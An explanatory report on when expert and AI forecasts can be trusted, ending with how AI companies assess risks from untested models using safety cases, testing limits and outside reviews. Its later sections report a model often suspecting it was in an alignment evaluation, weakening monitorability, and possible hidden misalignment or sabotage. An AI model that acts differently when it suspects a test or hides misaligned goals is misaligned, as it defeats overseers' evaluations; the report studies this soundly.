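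AI systems seem to forecast less accurately when a question is conditional, such as how much the cost of nuclear power will fall if governments double research spending. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 believed that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they had no recent measurements.

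A government may not be able to learn what its decision would achieve even from a perfect conditional forecast. For example, governments might double spending on fusion because an experiment had just succeeded. Fusion power would then tend to arrive sooner when spending doubled, even if the extra money made no difference. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, which is impossible with a real research budget.

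AI systems have also underestimated progress in AI, as their 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 showed. Averaging their forecasts with people's would not have corrected this, because the best human forecasters made the same error. One possible cause is the weight given to the status quo. Metaculus instructs its own AI systems that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions, but it lowers forecasts of AI progress, which have usually been too low.

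## What separates reliable judgments from unreliable ones?

Better methods of collecting judgments help only if the experts know something useful. A government deciding whether to fund a new reactor has to assess its experts' knowledge long before the reactor runs. Psychologists have studied when experience produces skill, and results from energy, medicine, aerospace and computing suggest more specific signs that a judgment is reliable.

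### When does experience produce skill?

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns met both conditions, and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Share traders do not meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein were surprised to agree on most points, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were very good.

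Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different tasks. Studies of clinical psychologists found poor judgment, while studies of physicists found skill. Shanteau lists livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots among the occupations with good judgment, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those with poor judgment. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. The wind experts of 2015 similarly predicted the size of turbines much better than the cost of electricity.

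People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting that they would develop the disease, and he was always right because his hands were infecting them. Hogarth and colleagues call an environment "wicked" if the experience people learn from does not match what they have to predict. This happens when failures are missing from that experience, or when people have to predict beyond its range. The Shuttle's first 24 flights gave NASA prompt and clear feedback, but it was misleading because a rare failure had not yet occurred.

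The table lists some of Shanteau's conditions and how far a system that nobody has built can meet them.

| Experts do better when | Can an unbuilt system meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| They get feedback | Only on parts, prototypes and older systems |
| The task repeats | Not for the first unit |
| The task concerns things, not behaviour | For performance, but not for use |
| The situation is stable | Rarely, because designs and markets change |
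| They can divide the problem into parts | Often, but the parts may affect each other |
| Decision aids are common | Sometimes, such as cost formulas and simulations |

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied the full list of conditions to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It found that such predictions clearly met only one, that people expect some errors. The paper recommends dividing the problem into parts as far as possible. That can help, but the early reactor studies did it thoroughly and still left out some of the ways accidents happened.

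These theories have two weaknesses as a guide to technology forecasts. First, Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, whereas an expert in a formal elicitation can look up data and do calculations. Second, it is hard to tell beforehand whether an environment is predictable. Kahneman and Klein based their conclusion that long-term political forecasting was impossible largely on experts' failure to beat newspaper readers at it. In later tournaments, some people consistently forecast politics well, although over much shorter periods. A group may therefore fail only because the wrong people were forecasting, or because they were asked to forecast too far ahead.

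### Signs in the technology

**A long measured trend** is the best-supported basis for a reliable judgment. Simple extrapolation beat most experts on the cost of solar power, and it would have prevented many of the errors about AI benchmarks. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in other fields, mostly psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with a formula's. The formula did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the rest. One reason is that people, unlike formulas, often give different answers to the same data.

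Trends can stop, which is evidence against this marker. Chip speeds stopped rising at the forecast rate, and the lowest known exponent for matrix multiplication barely changed for decades, then fell within weeks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether a trend would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passes this test fairly well, since many firms in many places were pushing in the same direction. A forecast based on the dates of the agricultural and industrial revolutions does not, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could have moved those dates by centuries. The test depends on the imagination of whoever applies it, and its inventors call it new and unrefined.

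**A tested physical model** can show that a trend is about to stop. For example, engineers who understood how chips produce heat had reason to doubt the industry's forecasts of clock speed. But a model can fail outside the conditions it was tested in, as NASA's formula for O-ring erosion did. Forecasters should therefore ask whether a model was tested and what range of conditions the tests covered.

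There is good evidence that judgments are more reliable when a technology has a strong **similarity to built systems**. In RAND's study of 44 pioneer plants, estimates were worse when more of the technology was unproven. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that these plants cost, on average, more than twice their initial estimates. A year after opening, about half were still producing less than 75% of their planned output. The Delta rocket, which reused proven parts, had few of the early failures common in new launchers.

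However, expert judgments about familiar technology can be unreliable too. Engineers' cost estimates for railways were still far too low after well over a century of building them. People can also easily deny that a new technology resembles earlier ones when the comparison is inconvenient, as NASA officials did when they argued that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply to the Shuttle.

**Small, repeatable units** let makers learn quickly and give forecasters a lot of data. Solar panels are the best example, but experts forecast their cost badly, while extrapolating the learning curve worked fairly well. Small units therefore seem to be a better reason to trust a trend than to trust an expert. Small reactors do not yet have this advantage.

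### Signs in the question

**A short horizon** should help, since less can change and forecasters get feedback sooner. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded far more often than longer ones, and forecasts of COVID-19 vaccines improved greatly between the spring and autumn of 2020. But Mullins's follow-up, which covered only forecasts of ten years or more, found that the horizon made almost no difference. Short-range forecasts can also miss, as when top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance to a mathematical result that came within months.

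People can also be badly wrong about the next few weeks of their own work. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students made their predictions near the end of the academic year, when they should have known how much work was left, but they took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted.

**Questions about capability** should be easier to answer than questions about use, because capability does not depend on how customers and governments behave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three things that forecasters often confuse: what a system can do, whether organisations deploy it, and how it changes society. Wise's study of forecasts made before 1940 found that predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the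 technology itself. In the AI Digest survey, too, forecasts of benchmark scores were better than forecasts of revenue and public concern.

But some of the worst recent errors were about capability. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 10% to the AI results that later occurred, while most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment by late 2026. Questions about use may sometimes look easier simply because society changes slowly, which usually makes "no change" a good answer.

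### Judges with a stake in the answer

Large construction projects provide the most evidence about forecasters who benefit from a particular answer. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final cost of 258 transport projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate when the decision to build was made. The final cost was higher in 86% of cases, and the average overrun was 28%. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. If the errors were only due to the difficulty of forecasting, overestimates should have been about as common as underestimates.

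There are two main explanations. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls the first optimism bias, a form of self-deception in which planners honestly expect things to go better than experience warrants. The second is strategic misrepresentation, in which they deliberately give a low figure to get the project approved. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that optimism bias is the main cause in small projects that senior managers ignore, and strategic misrepresentation in large ones with high political stakes.

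Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl think misstatement explains their results best. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives as one reason that the errors persisted for 70 years, when honest forecasters should have learned from them. It also cites two studies, one British and one American, in which planners and managers talked to researchers about misrepresenting figures.

The 70-year record is weaker evidence of lying than it seems. A planner may see only a few large projects finished in a career, too few to provide the quick, clear feedback that learning requires. Governments also tend to approve projects that look cheap, so even if honest estimates were too high as often as too low, the approved projects would mostly be those with low estimates. The students had no funding to win, yet their overrun was larger than that of the average transport project. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl acknowledge that they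 have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause.

A project's published budget can be deliberately low while its real budget is also an underestimate. The published budget for the Sydney Opera House was 7 million Australian dollars, and the building cost 102 million. According to the architect's son, the published figure was a political one, an eighth of the real budget. If so, the real budget was about 56 million, and the building still cost about 80% more than that.

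Honest optimism and deliberate underestimation need different remedies. An honest optimist will probably accept a correction based on similar past projects. Someone who underestimates to win approval can respond to that correction by lowering the next estimate further, so a funder also needs independent estimates and some penalty for misleading ones.

Choosing only judges with no stake has a serious drawback, however, because insiders often know more. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo note that a local government proposing a tunnel has both the most complete data about it and the strongest reason to understate its cost. In medicine, investigators were too optimistic about their own trials, but they distinguished successes from failures better than 137 oncologists who judged trials they mostly did not run (an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.52). This comparison is rough because the two studies covered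 different trials. In AI, company leaders' forecasts were often too early, but they missed by less than many independent experts, whose forecasts were too late.

The effect of having a stake in a technology can also be hard to separate from people's reasons for acquiring that stake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) corrects the 2012 review that found no difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions of human-level AI. The reviewers had apparently misread a spreadsheet column describing how each prediction was made as one identifying experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong redid the analysis with better categories, 54% of predictions by researchers working on general AI placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Working on general AI may have made people optimistic,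 but people who already expected it soon were also more likely to choose that work. The data are sparse, and nobody can yet tell which group was more accurate.

Where experts work and how they are questioned also affect their answers. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, combined 19 energy elicitations covering 215 experts. Academics expressed more uncertainty than experts from companies or government. Experts interviewed in person gave wider ranges and lower best-case costs than those who answered by post or online. Experts' ranges are often too narrow, so wider ones are probably an improvement, but the study did not compare them with actual costs.

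### Checks that need no outcome

Experts who sound certain are not necessarily reliable. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in their predictions, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the available information fits together, so several weak sources that repeat each other can make a person very sure. Three other checks are more useful than confidence for judging reliability.

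Analysts can first test whether an expert's answers are coherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules that any set of probabilities should satisfy. It applies them to AI models, but they hold equally for people:

- The chances that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%.
- Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.
- If one event implies another, the first cannot be more likely. Fusion power by 2040 implies fusion power by 2050, so an expert cannot give 40% to the first and 30% to the second.
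- For any two events, P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

The last rule catches errors that are hard to see. Suppose an engineer gives a 60% chance that a plant will be over budget, 50% that it will be late, 70% that at least one of these will happen and 20% that both will. Each figure looks reasonable, but the first two add up to 110% and the last two to 90%. These sums should be equal, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

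Incoherent answers are a good reason for doubt, but coherence is only a minimum requirement and weak evidence of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler note that an astrologer can reason consistently about the stars without predicting anything.

Reliable judgments also stay the same when irrelevant details change. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe, estate agents visited a house and estimated its value. The researchers had randomly varied the asking price in the information pack by up to 11% in either direction. The asking price significantly changed the agents' valuations, although they insisted it had no effect. Experts therefore cannot be relied on to notice this problem themselves, so analysts have to test for it by giving different people versions of the same question that differ only in irrelevant details.

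In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked about full automation in two ways. In one version, it asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, it asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not a fluke.

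Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different dates, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. Some may have thought about when employers would replace people, although both questions were only about what was feasible. Some of the gap may therefore come from different readings of the questions rather than contradictory beliefs, but a reader who sees only one of the dates cannot know that.

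A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. The organisers asked half of the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, in the raw answers about tasks, the first group's median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years, while the second group's median answer for the chance within 20 years was only 30%.

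Adamczewski combines all versions of the question into a median date of 2073 and finds that people have cited the answer about tasks far more often than the answer about occupations. Combining them prevents selective quotation, but an average of two conflicting answers can still be wrong. The gap between the answers is more useful to a planner than the average because it suggests that many respondents had no firm view about the date.

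Finally, analysts can challenge the reasons behind a forecast, for example with Klein's "premortem". A team describes its plan, then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. People tend to think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain, and the exercise lets them voice doubts they might otherwise keep quiet. Kahneman and Klein recommend it for reducing overconfidence but give no figures on whether it makes forecasts more accurate.

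The Air Force's objections to NASA's figures for booster failure show that such challenges can expose a bad estimate before an accident. But a well-reasoned forecast can still be wrong. In 1955 four leading computer scientists and mathematicians proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, expecting significant progress on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well organised, and consider the four the best experts available, but the problems proved far harder than the group expected. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade, although he had no background in computing and would have looked less reliable than the Dartmouth group on nearly every marker of expertise.

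### Why agreement can mislead

If twenty engineers independently reach the same cost estimate, it is probably about right. But engineers who studied the same textbooks and read the same reports are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of n experts then has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

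If experts' errors are independent, averaging twenty judgments reduces the error variance to 5% of a single expert's. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, it falls only to 52.5%, which is slightly worse than two independent experts would achieve. Even a thousand experts could not reduce it below 50%. The wind experts of 2015 seem to have had correlated errors, since most of them made the same error about cost.

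Disagreement among experts is a clearer sign of unreliability, because people who give very different answers to the same question cannot all be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that even people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

Experts may not realise how much they disagree. In AI Impacts' survey, 44% of those asked thought their view of when machines would do every task was not much different from a typical researcher's. Yet the middle 70% of respondents' estimates of the chance of this happening within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%. An analyst should therefore collect private answers before describing any view as a consensus, and look for experts who learned from different data.

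### Can the markers be told apart?

The evidence for these markers comes from only a few fields, and the markers tend to occur together. Solar panels are small, have a long cost record and resemble many panels already in use, while a first-of-a-kind reactor has none of these traits. Comparing the two cannot show which difference matters most, or whether all three reflect a single cause, such as how often people have built the technology before.

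A few cases separate the markers of reliable judgments from one another. Railways were familiar but their costs still overran, so similarity to built systems is not enough. The students' theses show that a short horizon is not enough either. Offshore wind farms are large but consist of repeated turbines, which suggests that repetition matters more than size. Each is one case or one group of related cases, and people identified most of the markers after they knew how the forecasts had turned out.

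Nobody can yet estimate how much weight each of the seven markers deserves, because too few technologies have well-documented forecasts. Each marker can be present or absent, which gives 128 combinations, far more than the number of such technologies. Counting how many markers a forecast satisfies would also be misleading, because a long trend, similar built systems and small repeated units may be one piece of evidence counted three times.

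## What can expert judgment contribute to the risk assessment of an AI system that cannot yet be tested?

A company planning a new AI model has to choose its security measures and set aside time for safety work before the model exists. It can test earlier models and ask experts how the new one will differ. It then has to decide how much to trust their answers, especially when they suggest that a disaster is very unlikely.

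### How small a risk can an argument establish?

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in 100 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The first term adds only about one in a billion, so the full risk is roughly 10,000 times the report's figure. Only checking the argument, not refining the original calculation, could change this estimate much.

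A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the stated risk. But if the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. If the stated risk is 10%, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes almost no difference to the estimate.

Ord and colleagues offer rough evidence of how common flaws are. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Many such errors would not change a paper's conclusion, so these rates cannot be applied directly to a risk assessment,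 but a flaw rate of one in 1,000 still looks optimistic for a long argument.

The flaw in an expert risk assessment can be in the theory, in the model that experts build from it, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

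A flaw in a risk assessment can go unnoticed for years. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, largely because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions and have not destroyed the Moon or stars. Their analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated annual risk.

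Five years after the collider started running, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion was therefore probably right, but the original argument had not properly justified it.

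Several independent arguments can support a lower risk estimate than a single argument can. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists gave three reasons why tiny black holes would not destroy the Earth, so that the second and third would still apply if the first was wrong. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. That chance could be as high as one in 1,000 if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far lower than either figure could support.

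AI companies make more modest claims, such as that a risk is "low" or "very low", but the same formula applies. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 0.1% but has a 5% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The full risk is then about 0.6%. At least one real assessment has had this kind of problem. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively gave the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons a worse rating after discovering a gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) that it had overlooked for eleven months.

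### How small a risk can testing establish?

Tests do not depend on a long chain of reasoning, but they cannot establish very low failure rates either. A common requirement for critical aircraft equipment is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A computer with exactly that failure rate would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing. By the rule of three, a computer would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it met the requirement.

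Testing more copies at once helps, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a target ten times as strict. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Correcting errors during testing does not solve the problem, because the remaining errors take longer and longer to find. In one program they examined, the failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed the first six errors. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

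A short test justifies only modest conclusions about long-term reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that someone with no prior opinion who sees a system run for a certain time without failing should give it a 50% chance of running as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is only about 0.1%. Anyone who concludes from such a test that the system will probably last a million hours must have been nearly convinced of it already, so almost all the support for that conclusion comes from expert judgment rather than from the test.

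A developer's good record has the same weakness. If a method has produced n safe systems out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next system is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe systems, that is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones. A more capable AI model differs from its predecessors in an important way.

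Testing has become much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) review their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They acknowledge that engineers can now simulate far longer tests, and they set no fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. However, doubts about the test set-up then matter more than the number of tests.

A company can run a finished AI model millions of times, but even that many tests cannot rule out rare dangerous answers. If three million tests produced none, the company could be 95% confident that the model gives a dangerous answer at most once in a million requests. At a billion requests a day, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The one-in-a-million limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

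It is getting harder to assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before companies release them. According to its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This does not prove that the model behaved differently because of it. But suppose a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, and that this happens in 96% of three million tests. Then only the other 120,000 tests are informative, and the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers rises from one in a million to one in 40,000.

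AISI also found that several properties that let developers monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers often have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, so this weakening also affects their ability to catch problems after release. All such evidence about a model that does not exist yet comes from its predecessors, so experts have to judge how much of it will still apply.

### How AI risk assessments use judgment

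Risk assessors can ask experts about the steps that lead to a disaster instead of the disaster itself. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, does this for cyberattacks. Its experts estimate how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would help an attacker, and a simulation combines their answers.

Moderate errors at each step can still multiply into a large error in the overall estimate. But researchers can test some steps separately and replace the experts' estimates with measurements. The trial of laboratory beginners made this possible for part of the biological risk.

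Another approach is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long written them. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think expert judgment will remain important in such arguments, because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

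An expert's doubt about a safety claim can add more to the estimated risk than the failure rate the expert claims. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a shutdown mechanism fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, we may know nothing about how often it fails. In the worst case it always fails, which makes the overall chance of failure about 1%, a thousand times the claimed limit.

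Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist without the company knowing. The report supports this claim with four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training methods designed to cause problems, an analysis of how the company trained the new models, and tests of the new models. Some of these arguments support only weaker conclusions. The training experiments, for example, suggest that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

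Four modest arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is only 0.16%. But if a single cause could defeat all four, that chance could be as high as 20%. For example, a model that recognises tests could invalidate the evidence from earlier models and from the new ones at once. Experts therefore have to judge how much the arguments depend on each other, as well as how strong each one is. The limitations Anthropic lists for its assessment include the possibility that models recognise tests without being detected, and that capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

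Companies have also tried to write risk assessments that cover future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early example. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. Stating the scope helps the company recognize when a new model needs a new assessment.

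An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In its August report, Anthropic rated this risk "low". According to the commentary on that report, models by then scored too close to the top of the company's best task-based tests for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

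METR found that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but readers could not tell from it how close the speedup was to two.

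The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for rapid progress. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. It was hard to tell from measurement alone whether the company had met the threshold, because the range around METR's estimate included figures well below two. METR notes that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

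METR's assessment led Cotra to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November the company said it might cross it imminently. On 10 November it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

A threshold that includes expected progress lets a company act before it has test results. Suppose better security takes nine months to install and a dangerous capability will arrive in six. A company that waits until it observes the capability will be unprotected for nine months, while one that starts now will be unprotected for three. But the company may spend money because of a wrong forecast. Forecasts of AI capabilities have also usually been too low, so a company that relies on them may still act too late.

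### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The most disputed judgments are about whether AI will cause human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave this a 0.38% chance by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among individuals, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for over twenty years, puts it above 95%.

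These figures do not all describe the same event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential risks to include anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching its potential, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. But different definitions cannot explain the eightfold gap between superforecasters and experts in the tournament, because both groups answered the same question.

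The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can normally justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases or a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither is available for extinction by AI, and that the estimates are therefore personal guesses expressed as numbers. Nobody can directly measure forecasters' skill at predicting extinction, and in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to governments restricting people's actions because of guesses that those people have no good reason to accept.

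Accepting small probabilities without evidence is also dangerous. Anyone can claim that something has a 1% chance of destroying the world, and even that chance would seem to justify almost any measure to prevent it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decision-makers often have no better numbers. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing also carries risks, so when a choice is unavoidable, somebody has to compare the options using whatever rough estimates exist. The paper adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the usual objections to acting on tiny probabilities do not apply.

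This last point does not answer the objection about evidence, since a large estimate can be as unsupported as a small one. Ord and colleagues note that dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but so could not dropping it, and nobody can describe a plausible way for either to happen. By contrast, researchers have described ways AI could cause a disaster, which is a good reason to investigate the possibility but does not justify any particular estimate.

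Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can show that 3% is a better estimate than 0.38%. But the estimates can be useful, because some decisions would be the same with either one.

### What can a rough estimate decide?

Suppose a precaution costs C and a disaster would cause a loss of L. If the precaution lowers the probability of the disaster by r, it reduces the expected loss by rL, so it is worth taking when r is greater than C/L.

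For example, an AI company could delay a release for extra safety work, at a cost of $200 million, to try to prevent a disaster that would cause $10 billion of damage. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 2%. The value of the work depends on the true risk and on how much of that risk the work would remove.

| | Average loss prevented if the risk is 1% | Average loss prevented if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
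| The work removes all the risk | $100 million | $1 billion |
| The work removes half the risk | $50 million | $500 million |

The work is not worth its cost at a risk of 1%, even if it is completely effective, but at 10% it is worth the cost even if it is only half effective.

If experts estimate the risk at 1%, the company does not have to be convinced that the true figure is 10% before it acts. Suppose it assigns a probability of q to the true figure being 10%, and otherwise accepts the experts' estimate. The average risk is then 1% + 9% × q, which exceeds 2% when q is more than about 11%. If the work would remove only half the risk, q must exceed a third.

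The experts' estimate could also be ten times too high, but the two errors do not cancel out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1%, a 25% chance that it is 0.1% and a 25% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 3%, three times the middle estimate. Uncertainty about a low estimate therefore often strengthens the case for a precaution, unless there is reason to think the experts exaggerate.

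The company can use the same method to work out what better evidence would be worth. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is 10% and an 80% chance that it is 1%. The average risk is then 2.8%, so the company should pay the $200 million. If a study could first reveal which figure is right, the company would pay for the work only if the risk was 10%, and accept an average loss of $100 million if it was 1%. Its average cost would fall to $120 million (0.2 × $200 million + 0.8 × $100 million), so it should be willing to pay up to $80 million for the study, as long as the results would arrive in time.

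A company that refuses to estimate the risk still implies an estimate through its decisions. If it rejects fully effective safety work purely because of its cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 2%. Stating that figure openly would let outsiders challenge it.

The loss from extinction is much harder to value in money, but the formula can still show when the disagreement about the probability of extinction matters. If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% justifies spending up to 0.038% of the loss on it, and the experts' estimate of 3% justifies spending up to 0.3%. The disagreement therefore matters only if the measure costs between 0.038% and 0.3% of the loss, because a cheaper one is justified on both estimates and a more expensive one on neither.

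The calculation leaves out the possibility that a delay might let a less careful competitor release a model first, which would reduce the benefit of delaying or even increase the total risk. It also leaves out that many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid something irreversible, in which case C/L is too high a threshold.

### Deciding on triggers in advance

When a decision depends on which estimate is right, planners can agree beforehand on what evidence would change the decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares this with military planning, in which officers prepare for a conflict without first agreeing on how likely it is. It gives two examples of developments that should make governments reconsider plans based on slow AI progress: AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI systems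 that have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction may still be able to agree on which events should trigger a response and what that response should be. Such agreement may be more useful to a government than a single probability, because a forecast of a 20% chance of disaster does not show whether a particular policy would make the disaster less likely.

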